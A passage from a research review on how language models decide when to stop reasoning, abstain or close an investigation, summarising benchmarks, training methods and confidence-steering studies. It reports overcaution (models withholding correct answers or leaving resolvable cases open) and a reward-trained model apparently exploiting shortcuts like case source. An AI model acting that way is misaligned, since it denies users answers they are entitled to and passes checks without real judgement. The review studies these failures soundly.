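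Their other rule, Maxwise, has a firmer guarantee. Every 250 tokens, the program divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens. It records the highest value each trace reaches. With 99 traces from complete problems and a 5% limit on false stops, the program sets its threshold at the 95th lowest value. If a new complete problem comes from the same source, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of being above the threshold.

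The guarantee covers only false stops on complete problems, not whether the rule catches incomplete ones or whether the model's answers are right. It can also fail if users' questions differ in kind from those used to set the threshold, so Xie and colleagues set the threshold on one collection of maths problems and tested it on four others, using 12 reasoning models. For comparison, they also ran the same procedure with DEER's confidence score.

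| Test | Model abstains without a rule, incomplete | Maxwise stops, complete | Maxwise stops, incomplete | DEER's score stops, complete | DEER's score stops, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 5.4% | 70.9% | 5.1% | 37.3% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 5.5% | 48.7% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 3.2% | 73.4% | 16.7% | 62.3% |
| MMLU (maths) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 75.3% | 20.2% | 52.6% |

Maxwise saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on incomplete problems. It did worst on UMWP, partly because many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Renewal caught slightly fewer incomplete problems but made fewer false stops. Prompts telling the models to answer only if confident, or to criticise unreasonable problems, hardly raised abstention except on MMLU, where abstention reached 12% to 15%.

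These rules work only if models express their doubts in writing. A developer who trained a model to write shorter or more confident traces could remove these expressions of doubt without making the model any better at judging evidence. Even with the rules, a developer has to choose whether the system then says "I don't know" or asks the user for the missing number.

### Could long traces be careful checking?

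A long reasoning trace may be sensible when tokens are cheap and errors have serious consequences. A nurse who does a multiplication twice hasn't wasted her time if the first result was right, because she couldn't be sure it was right when she started again.

Caldarella and colleagues' results partly support this defence. They stopped models once their answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. The average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. When they waited for five unchanged steps, accuracy was 64.3%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Presumably some traces had gone from a right answer to a wrong one and would have recovered if the program hadn't stopped them.

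Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra thinking depends on the price. On GPQA, full thinking used 4,441 more tokens per question than DEER and raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. That is about 178,000 tokens for each extra right answer, or 89p at £5 per million tokens. This is a low price for getting a child's dose of medicine right, but probably too much for a pub quiz answer. However, the difference in accuracy is only five of 198 questions, so another run could give a very different figure.

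The defence is much weaker for questions with a missing premise, where models kept thinking after expressing the right doubt and usually answered anyway. It also fails if further thinking loses more right answers than it gains, because the thinking then does harm even if token use doesn't matter. Guan and colleagues found that most late steps left accuracy unchanged, but in some late stretches more steps lowered accuracy than raised it.

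Better data could settle how much of the extra thinking is useful checking. Researchers could pick stopping points without using the right answers, as DEER does, and count how many wrong answers later thinking corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. They could also test whether models think longer after a trial answer they are unsure of than after one they are confident in. Even more directly, they could ask the same question with different penalties for a wrong answer. If models think longer because errors are heavily penalized, their traces should be longer when an error loses 100 points than when it loses 0.1.

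## Do agents know when they have gathered enough evidence, and can they be taught?

An agent can look for missing evidence, for example by asking for a child's weight or searching the child's notes. To stop at the right point, it has to tell whether it has enough evidence and, if not, whether another question or search is likely to help.

### Answering before the search succeeds

Shao and colleagues studied agents that answer factual questions by searching. People annotated 190 records of these agents at work, and a language model labelled 28,493. In their scheme, the ideal agent answers as soon as its evidence is both clear and sufficient.

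They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with and without worked examples in its prompt. They also tested four search agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
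| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four trained agents answered prematurely less often than the untrained model. Search-R1 had the fewest premature answers, but it also failed most often to answer when it had good evidence, so its low rate partly reflects a general tendency not to answer. ASearcher's result is more impressive because it nearly halved premature answers with little increase in missed answers.

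The trained agents became more likely to answer as their evidence improved, but even on a turn with good evidence, ASearcher answered only 19.3% of the time and Search-R1 8.5%. These rates understate how often the agents eventually answer, because an agent gets another chance on the next turn. An agent with a 20% chance of answering on each turn has a 67% chance of answering within five turns.

Some of the delay is also sensible, since evidence labelled good may settle only one step of a longer question. In one case, an agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It read that the comedian Jack Dee had won the first series, in 2001, kept searching to check which series the question meant, then answered "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues count the extra searches as unnecessary. But Channel 5 didn't take over the programme until 2011, so the agent had good reason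 to check and, if anything, stopped too soon.

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) quotes a much higher figure from the same research, that search agents trained by reward answered too early in 76.5% of cases. Shao and colleagues do give this figure when they discuss the timing of answers, but their count of premature answers for the same agents is 35.3%. The two percentages may describe different sets of cases. If agents answered too early in 76.5% of the cases where they never reached good evidence, and those early answers made up 35.3% of all cases, then agents never reached good evidence in about 46% of cases, which is plausible. The lower figure is safer to quote because it is more clearly defined.

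Agents also write short assessments of what they still lack, which should guide the decision to stop. Shao and colleagues found that the evidence often didn't support these assessments. Even when Search-R1 had good evidence, only 12% of its assessments passed. However, any assessment that makes no factual claim fails under the labelling rules, so "I still need the director's birthplace" would fail even if it were correct.

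### Stopping at the first plausible page

These search agents are small by the standards of late 2026, and DoGBench tests much larger models on longer tasks. In each of its 292 tasks, an agent receives the files of a real software project and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the user guide. The agent must decide whether the guide needs an edit and, if so, write one. The best of seven agents scored 47.3 out of 100.

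Liu and colleagues then looked for the causes of the faults in 1,267 edits. In 33.1% of them, the agent had found related material but stopped before reading the file that would have settled the matter, and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page and didn't check whether the change affected other pages. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a reliable stopping rule.

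Some agents also treated a lack of evidence as evidence. They searched the guide for a feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose. But the search would also have found nothing if the omission were accidental, and the gap could be what the task required them to fix.

An agent could stop investigating early and then spend a long time writing and revising an incomplete account, so premature closure didn't make the agents' work short. The number of actions also barely rose with the difficulty of the task (the correlation was only 0.03). A developer therefore can't find premature closure by looking for short records, and requiring a minimum number of steps might only add more revision.

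This audit started with faulty edits and looked back at what the agent had done, so we can't use it to determine how often an agent stopped early and still wrote a good edit, or whether reading one more file would have prevented the fault. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents, though the results are unflattering to such agents.

The decision whether to edit at all is easier to score. GPT-5.5 edited in 25 of the 35 tasks that needed no edit, and failed to edit in 3 of the 82 that needed one. Claude Opus 4.8 made 5 unnecessary edits but missed 17 necessary ones. The difference may come partly from how readily each agent edits. Some of the "no edit" labels may be wrong, because they are based only on whether anyone changed the guide within 90 days.

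Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, give agents still more freedom. An agent receives a database and the name of something in it, such as a patient or a company, with no question and no limit on the number of steps. It decides when it has learned enough to write a report. The researchers check the reports against 2,058 facts taken mostly from doctors' notes, company filings and surveys that the agent can't see. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with an average score of 47.7%. An agent may score low because it stopped too early or because it spent a long time in the wrong tables, and the score alone doesn't show which. It is also unclear how much evidence would be enough when there is no question to answer.

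A medical study gives a clearer example of premature closure. Bi and colleagues took 20 published case reports and checked whether each record contained the finding that confirms the diagnosis. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a firm conclusion in all eight cases that contained it, but also in eight of the twelve that didn't. Twenty cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the model concludes too early.

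### Teaching with pairs of conversations

The obvious way to teach stopping is to show a model conversations that ended at the right point. But a conversation that ends at the right point is usually longer than one that should continue, so the model may learn only to stop after a while. CaRT, a method by Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, uses pairs of conversations to prevent this:

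1. GPT-4o plays both the doctor and the patient in 1,233 diagnosis problems, while Llama 3.1 8B attempts a diagnosis after each exchange.
2. The researchers cut a conversation just after an exchange that raises the success rate by at least 50%, and use it as an example of when to stop.
3. They replace only that exchange with a different question and answer, chosen so that the success rate is below 30%. This version becomes an example of when to continue.
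4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, covering what the doctor knows and what is still missing.
5. The researchers train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write such explanations and then decide.

Suppose a patient has a racing heart and shortness of breath. When the doctor asks a fifth question, the patient says the attacks come suddenly, with intense fear and no physical trigger, which might make a panic attack the likely diagnosis. In the altered version, the fifth question is about diet instead. Both conversations contain five exchanges, so the model can't use length to tell them apart.

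The researchers tested each model by giving it 20-exchange conversations, one exchange at a time, until it chose to stop. A separate model had written the questions. The untrained model and a model trained on ordinary examples did about as well as the rule that always stops at a model's average stopping turn, while CaRT did better. On 200 skin problems, which were outside its training, CaRT still beat the rule, though by less, and the other two models did worse than it.

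The researchers plotted how often each model chose to stop at each point in three conversations. In these plots, the model trained on ordinary examples responded to length, while the models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after the decisive exchange. Three conversations can only illustrate this difference, but the comparison with the fixed rule supports the same conclusion.

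The paired conversations helped most, and the benefit of the written explanations is less certain. On 102 original and altered conversations, a model trained on pairs without explanations chose correctly 84.9% of the time. A model trained with explanations as well was right only 66.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues think the model without explanations had fitted this kind of example too closely. Their evidence is that a classifier predicted the right decision more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with explanations. But they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance.

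The researchers also trained a model to state its confidence in the diagnosis and stop at 80%. This slightly improved the model trained on ordinary examples but didn't noticeably improve the full method, perhaps because the explanations already contained the same information.

For mathematics, the researchers had Qwen3-1.7B write a full reasoning trace for each of 2,000 problems. They cut every trace at ten places and labelled a cut "stop" if answering there succeeded more often than continuing. To make the contrasting example, they went back to an earlier point in the same trace, because changing a single step usually didn't affect the success rate. On AIME 2025 problems, the model trained this way got more answers right with fewer tokens than the untrained model or one trained on ordinary examples.

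However, unlike with the medical pairs, the model could learn to use length as a clue in the mathematical pairs, because a trace cut at an earlier point is shorter. The result shows that training can help a model stop thinking at a better point, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to recognize a decisive step.

CaRT's model can only stop and diagnose or continue. It never has to conclude that the available evidence can't answer the question, which real investigators sometimes have to do. Bi and colleagues built their dataset, Nautil, around the possibility that the evidence is insufficient.

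### An accident with no known cause

Nautil contains 731 investigations, 412 from official reports on accidents and vehicle defects and 319 from server failures at an internet company. The investigators didn't determine the cause in 276 of the 412 official cases.

An agent receives a short brief, the first few pieces of evidence, and a list of neutral titles for the rest. A typical file contains 115 items. On each turn, the agent writes a note on its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns, it has to declare the case closed and give the cause, or declare it not closed and say what is missing.

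One test case is about the cause of a small aircraft accident and has a file of 15 items. The aircraft failed to climb on two attempts. On the third takeoff, it rose about 20 feet and hit trees.

The aircraft was within its weight limits, which makes weak engine power a natural suspect. In a compression test after the accident, one cylinder gave less than 50 psi, while the others gave about 75. Another record shows that nobody supervised the test, so the low reading doesn't settle the matter. The maintenance records were unavailable, and investigators couldn't reach the person who had examined the engine. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons, so Nautil counts the case as one that should stay open.

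Three models reached different conclusions:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a small untrained model, treated the compression reading as proof of a serious engine defect and closed the case.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash concluded that the engine had lost power. It added that the exact mechanical reason for the low compression was unknown, but still closed the case.
- A version of Qwen3.5-9B that Bi and colleagues had fine-tuned left the case open. It explained that an unsupervised test couldn't establish that the engine failed during this flight, and listed the missing records.

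The first answer is a clear case of both premature closure and overstatement. Gemini's is harder to judge, because the official report also attributes the accident to a loss of power. Gemini was wrong only if the question requires the reason for that loss. The fine-tuned model was too cautious compared with the official finding, because it called the reason for hitting the trees "unresolved". Labelling answers "closed" or "not closed" can therefore hide a disagreement about how deep an explanation has to go.

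### Finding the cause and overstating it

The main test uses 64 cases from official reports: 23 are determined and should be closed, and 41 are undetermined and should stay open. Gemini identified the right cause in 84% of the cases. It closed all 23 determined cases, but also 17 of the 41 undetermined ones. According to the main judge, the language model GPT-6 Sol, 91% of Gemini's answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it.

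That 91% depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in 55% of the same answers. On a separate sample of 50 answers from other models, it agreed with GPT-6 Sol about overstatement only half the time, little better than chance. A third judge, Grok 4.7, mostly agreed with GPT-6 Sol. All three found far less overstatement in models that Bi and colleagues had trained, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

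To train their model, Bi and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol write example investigations. GPT-6 Sol saw the official analysis and wrote evidence requests and notes leading to a conclusion that matched it. Each note listed hypotheses and marked each one as open, favoured or weakened. A program and a further review by GPT-6 Sol discarded most of the examples, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 545 of the rest.

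Fine-tuning reduced overstatement from 97% to 35%, by GPT-6 Sol's judgment. The share of causal claims based on evidence the model had read rose from 26% to 78%. But the model had mostly learned to claim less and to support its claims, since it identified the right cause only slightly more often, in 56% of cases instead of 54%.

When trained without examples of open cases, the model never left an undetermined case open. With those examples, it left 93.5% open, but it also closed only 44.9% of the cases it should have closed. It was often vague about what was missing, and a hospital would find "more information is needed" much less useful than "weigh the child again". The model named specific missing evidence in 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini did so in all of its open cases.

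### Could the source give the answer away?

Bi and colleagues compare their models with the source-only rule, which reads no evidence. The rule closes every case from the transport and chemical-safety boards and leaves the American aviation and vehicle-defect cases open. It gets 18 of the 23 determined cases and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones right.

The table includes a second trained model, which Bi and colleagues made by giving the fine-tuned one further training by reward.

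| Model or rule | Closes determined cases | Leaves undetermined cases open | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy within each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3% | 85.4% | 81.8% | 73.0% |
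| Source-only rule | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% |

No model clearly beats the source-only rule on overall balanced accuracy. Within each source, Gemini and the rewarded model stay well above the rule's 50%, so they must be using something other than the source. But only three of the aviation cases and two of the vehicle cases should be closed, so one decision can change the score a lot. On the boards' 23 cases, the rewarded model scored 78.7%, the fine-tuned model 70.2% and Gemini 70.0%, and these differences could be due to chance.

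A model that ignores the source could still use other clues, such as the kind of accident. Bi and colleagues therefore also ran the evidence-removal test, removing the evidence that GPT-6 Sol cited.

One of these cases concerns side air bags. The file of 27 items includes 5,235 warranty claims for replacement parts, a manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. The official finding was that faulty connectors could switch off the air bag. The fine-tuned model closed the case when two unrelated items were removed, and it cited the repair campaign. It left the case open when the campaign and the crash tests were removed, because the warranty claims suggested a faulty part but didn't prove why each part had failed. The untrained model closed the case on the warranty claims alone.

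The researchers repeated this test on 23 cases from official reports:

| Model | Closes the control file | Closes without the cited evidence | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 52.2% | 26.1% | −26.1 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded | 76.8% | 60.9% | −15.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 |

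Gemini did well on the first test but kept closing cases after the researchers removed the grounds for a conclusion. The fine-tuned model closed half as many of these cases. It also closed fewer cases as the researchers removed more of the cited evidence, from 50.7% of complete files to 39.1% with two-fifths of that evidence gone and 29.0% with three-quarters gone.

With 23 cases, the fine-tuned model's advantage over Gemini could still be due to chance. The advantage holds up better on 20 cases, including server failures, in which a check found no sign that the remaining items repeated the missing evidence. Gemini may also have been justified in closing some of the reduced files based on the remaining evidence.

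The list of hypotheses in each note seems to affect how a model responds to missing evidence. A model trained without the list had slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 76.3%, but removing the cited evidence lowered its closures by only 8.7 points. This smaller drop could be chance on the 23 official cases, though the difference is clearer when server failures are included. Keeping track of which hypotheses each item supports may help a model notice when that support is missing.

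### Rewarding only the decision

The fine-tuned model closed cases too rarely, so Bi and colleagues trained it further with rewards. The model attempted each case eight times. An attempt earned one point if its decision on whether to close the case matched the label and lost one if it didn't, with small deductions for errors such as citing evidence the model hadn't read. Training then favoured the attempts that scored above the average for their case.

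This raised balanced accuracy from 69.2% to 83.3%, mainly because the model now closed 81.2% of the determined cases. But in the removal test, closures fell by only 15.9 points, compared with 26.1 before. The model also discussed competing explanations in 17% of its answers, down from 38%.

A likely reason is that a correct decision earned the same point however the model reached it. The model scored no more for closing a case because of a decisive crack in a propeller than for closing it because accidents of that type usually have a known cause. The researchers drew cases equally from every combination of source and label so that knowing the source alone would earn nothing on average, but they couldn't rule out every other shortcut.

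The results fit this explanation. After the rewards, the model left 85.4% of undetermined cases open, but only 39.1% of determined cases whose cited evidence had been removed. If it judged only sufficiency, and the removal really did make the evidence insufficient, it should treat the two alike. Something left in the determined cases still seems to lead it to close them, which could be a superficial clue or other good evidence. The change in the removal test is also small enough that chance could explain it on these 23 cases.

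Rewarding the quality of the conclusion made matters worse. When every attempt also earned points from a language model's checklist, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. Bi and colleagues suggest that when all eight attempts were wrong, the checklist still ranked them, so training rewarded the best-written wrong answers and made the model more reluctant to close cases. Counting the checklist only when the decision was right avoided this. It produced a balanced accuracy of 73.0% and a drop of 20.3 points in the removal test, a reasonable compromise if dependence on evidence matters more than balanced accuracy.

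The rewarded model's 83.3% is harder to trust because of how its training stage was chosen. Bi and colleagues saved the model at several stages and picked one using a set of cases that included 22 of the 64 test cases. On the other 42, it scored 86.4%, but the source-only rule scored 98.3%, so those cases are too easy to guess from the source to show that the model learned something better. The fine-tuned model's score isn't affected by the overlap, because the researchers chose that model before using the test set.

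Another weakness is that GPT-6 Sol wrote the training examples, chose the evidence to remove and judged most of the answers, so a model could score well by imitating its habits. It may also have influenced the labels. Bi and colleagues say that the labels for official cases come from the reports, but in a note to one table they say that GPT-6 Sol's original verdicts define them. The verdicts should mostly match the reports, since a program rejected any example that contradicted its report. The labels for the server failures, which have no official report, are much less reliable. When GPT-6 Sol reinvestigated 39 of these failures under the test's rules, it closed only 5, although all 39 were labelled as cases that should be closed.

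### Does the training carry over?

Bi and colleagues also tested their models on 141 cases of unfamiliar kinds, including pipeline accidents, medical cases and faults in a simulated chemical plant. Balanced accuracy rose from 50.6% for the untrained model to 61.7% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after training with rewards, close to Gemini's 68.9%. But here too, the kind of case nearly determined the label, and within any one kind no model was clearly better than chance. The fine-tuned model remained cautious on new subjects, closing none of the 18 software faults it should have closed, but there is little sign that its ability to judge evidence carried over.

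The models also had trouble with long files. In files with more than 100 items, the fine-tuned model usually read only 30 to 40. On the 20 longest files, when the rewarded model chose what to read, it closed 93% of the determined cases and fully matched the main cause in 8 of 60 answers. When it received the whole file at once, it closed 61% and fully matched the main cause in 16 of 56 answers. So it closed cases more often when it had read less, but was right less often. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and length limits, which may explain part of this.

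Training a model to abstain on single questions is no substitute for training it to judge when an investigation has enough evidence. Abstain-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained to abstain in this way, ended 44% of its investigations without declaring the case either closed or open. Before that training, the model did so in 32%, so handling a long investigation was probably much of the difficulty.

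Bi and colleagues conclude that knowing when to close a case doesn't come with general ability, and Gemini's results support them. GPT-6 Sol's results fit that conclusion less well. Without any fine-tuning on these files, it had a balanced accuracy of 81.8%, and removing the cited evidence reduced its closures by 47.8 points, far more than for any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in only 5% of its answers. The test favours GPT-6 Sol, because the researchers removed exactly the evidence it had relied on and compared its answers with references that included its own earlier ones. In a fairer test, a different model or human investigators would choose which evidence to remove. If GPT-6 Sol still stopped closing cases, some large models would already have much of the skill that Bi and colleagues had to teach a small one.

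## Does an internal estimate of confidence drive these decisions?

A sentence such as "the evidence is insufficient" doesn't reveal whether the model assessed the evidence. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network for something that does the job of the nurse's sense of how sure she is. Three findings together would make a strong case for assessment:

1. Some internal state differs between right answers and wrong ones.
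2. Changing that state changes whether the model answers.
3. The reasons the model gives match the state that produced the decision.

The first two may be enough for a kind of assessment. In Srinivasan's example, Nour judges her host correctly without being able to say why, and a model could likewise stop reasoning at the right point for reasons that never appear in its text. The third matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model's explanation.

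### Does confidence predict the decision?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to pick one of the four. The researchers used other questions to rescale the probability each model gave its choice, so that it matched how often the model was right. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

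GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty over 20 runs, its topic, and how much relevant text Wikipedia had. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of any of these, which counts against the model only sorting questions by type.

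GPT-4o's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer, and 69.1% of those it later chose to answer. If its answers stayed the same between rounds, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

In another round, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and its own confidence had about equally strong effects. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining where the threshold T equals its confidence C. The researchers' fitted rule puts GPT-4o's switching point, in percentages, at about

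T = 1.80C − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. By the same fitted formula, at a threshold of 10% it needed about 60% confidence to be more likely to answer than abstain. This helps explain why it declined 47% of questions at that threshold, the figure Moon cites. The shift from abstaining to answering was also gradual. At 80% confidence and a 10% threshold, the formula still implies that the model would abstain about a quarter of the time.

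Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice and mentioned no penalty for doing so. Wording also affected Gemma, which rarely abstained under GPT-4o's prompt. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so its results show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

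These findings are compatible with those for the ten models that hardly reacted to a thousandfold increase in the penalty, because a model can use its confidence to choose which questions to decline without adjusting how much confidence it requires.

### What happens when researchers change the confidence?

A prediction doesn't establish a cause, since something else about a question could lower the confidence and also make the model abstain. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal activity directly, with a technique called activation steering:

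1. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best option to abstaining, and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged the network's activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a list of numbers that points from low confidence to high.
3. On 500 other questions, they added this difference to the network's activity, or subtracted it, and recorded whether Gemma abstained.

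Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

That division is less informative than it looks. Gemma abstained by printing the number 5, and its "confidence in abstaining" was the probability it gave to printing 5. The researchers built their steering direction partly from this probability, so it isn't surprising that adding it changed how often the model printed 5. The experiment establishes that a state inside the network controls the decision, but leaves open whether that state is an estimate of how likely the model is to be right, particularly since the direction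 came from 50 questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly.

### Likely to be right, or ready to answer?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question, rated its confidence, and was then told for the first time that it could withhold the answer from a user. Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model gave from those it withheld. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second score was higher by 0.16 on average. Confidence calculated from token probabilities predicted correctness and the decision to withhold about equally well.

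This gap alone proves little. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the forecast gives more than a 50% chance of rain. The forecast perfectly predicts whether she takes an umbrella but is less accurate about rain, even though it contains only information about rain. Similarly, stated confidence could reflect only a rough estimate of correctness, which the model compares with a threshold.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four ordinary models, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for correctness was 0.49. Stated confidence in these models therefore seems to partly reflect readiness to stand by an answer, which has little connection to whether the answer is right. This argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence for an answer, which is more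 doubtful for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long trace. In four of the seven comparisons for those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned withholding anything. One probe scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, while another scored only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Before the model answered, the scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared once there was an answer to evaluate.

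Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 with a direction built from its high and low confidence ratings. The ratings came from the first round, which had no option to abstain, and this removes much of the difficulty with the earlier experiment. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, even after Kumaran removed the part of the direction shared with token probabilities. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering.

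The model may form this evaluation even when no one asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models work out their confidence only when asked for it or already while answering. The steering study cites this paper as evidence that they do it automatically while answering.

A model's readiness to answer can also change while its knowledge stays the same. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues found that telling a model to play a role mainly affects its willingness to answer and has much less effect on how it represents what it knows. The change in willingness works through about 0.5% of the model's neurons (the network's basic units). A developer who writes "you are an experienced doctor" into a prompt could alter how much support the model requires before answering without giving it any more medical knowledge.

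### A default of declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, shows one thing that a model's readiness to answer can depend on. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular replies. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and tracked which features strengthened or weakened others.

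When a user asks about a named person, the model's features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress that default. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It says that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the features for a known name, the model said that Batkin played chess.

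The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that it recognised his name well enough to suppress the default, but couldn't recall any of his papers.

When this model declines to answer about an unfamiliar person, an internal state produces the refusal, and changing that state removes it. The model is therefore doing more than copying the tone of cautious writers. But the state tracks whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has evidence for the particular answer. This mechanism may also help explain why models of many kinds sometimes make up answers with high certainty, a finding Liu and colleagues cite from Simhi and colleagues.

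The tracing also relies on an approximation that doesn't reproduce the network exactly, and the Anthropic researchers say their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Information that a model may not use

Reasoning models seem to contain more information about whether their answers are correct than they use. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to predict, from a model's internal activity partway through a reasoning trace, whether its current answer was correct. The predictions were well calibrated, and ending the trace when the probe gave a high probability of correctness saved a large share of the tokens. Without the probe, the models often kept checking answers that were already right. The paper concludes that the models can verify their answers but don't use this ability efficiently.

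The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A probe can find a pattern that has no effect on what the network does next. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, so it can learn to link a pattern to correctness even if nothing in the network uses that pattern. The classifier that predicted stopping decisions from the CaRT model's activity has the same limitation.

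To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to disrupt that information and see what changes. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using a model trained only on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checks each attempt and writes whether it succeeded. The researchers found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, could stop this checking from working.

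This is good evidence that the model's verdicts depend on an internal comparison, but the target is in the prompt, so the model only has to check whether two numbers match. There is no such simple criterion for deciding whether a compression test explains an engine failure. Lee and colleagues found similar components in a general reasoning model, but this doesn't show that those components also judge evidence.

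### Choices instead of self-reports

Christopher Ackerman tested models with two games that don't rely on self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and it does best by keeping the questions it is likely to get right. In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its previous answer was wrong but can't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Recent models showed some ability to judge which questions they would get right and to predict their own answers, but *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the evidence as limited and dependent on context.

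Cacioli's own test covered 20 models and 524 questions. On most questions, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The main measure is how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. Eight models had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points. Five others, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although almost all of them were correct.

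In another task, the model first chose whether to answer on its own, answer with a hint, or decline. A correct answer earned one point, a correct answer with a hint earned half a point, and declining earned a quarter of a point.

| Model | Extra withdrawals of wrong answers, in percentage points | Answered without a hint | Score on the hint task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 98.6% | 0.910 |
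| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 84.7% | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 98.6% | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | At least 97% | 0.910 |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 can recognise their errors afterwards but don't regulate their behaviour beforehand, while Haiku does both. The payoffs suggest another reading, because a model that took a hint would earn only half a point even if the hint guaranteed success. It should therefore answer directly whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. GPT-5.4 was right on roughly 84% of these questions, so it may have had few occasions to ask for a hint.

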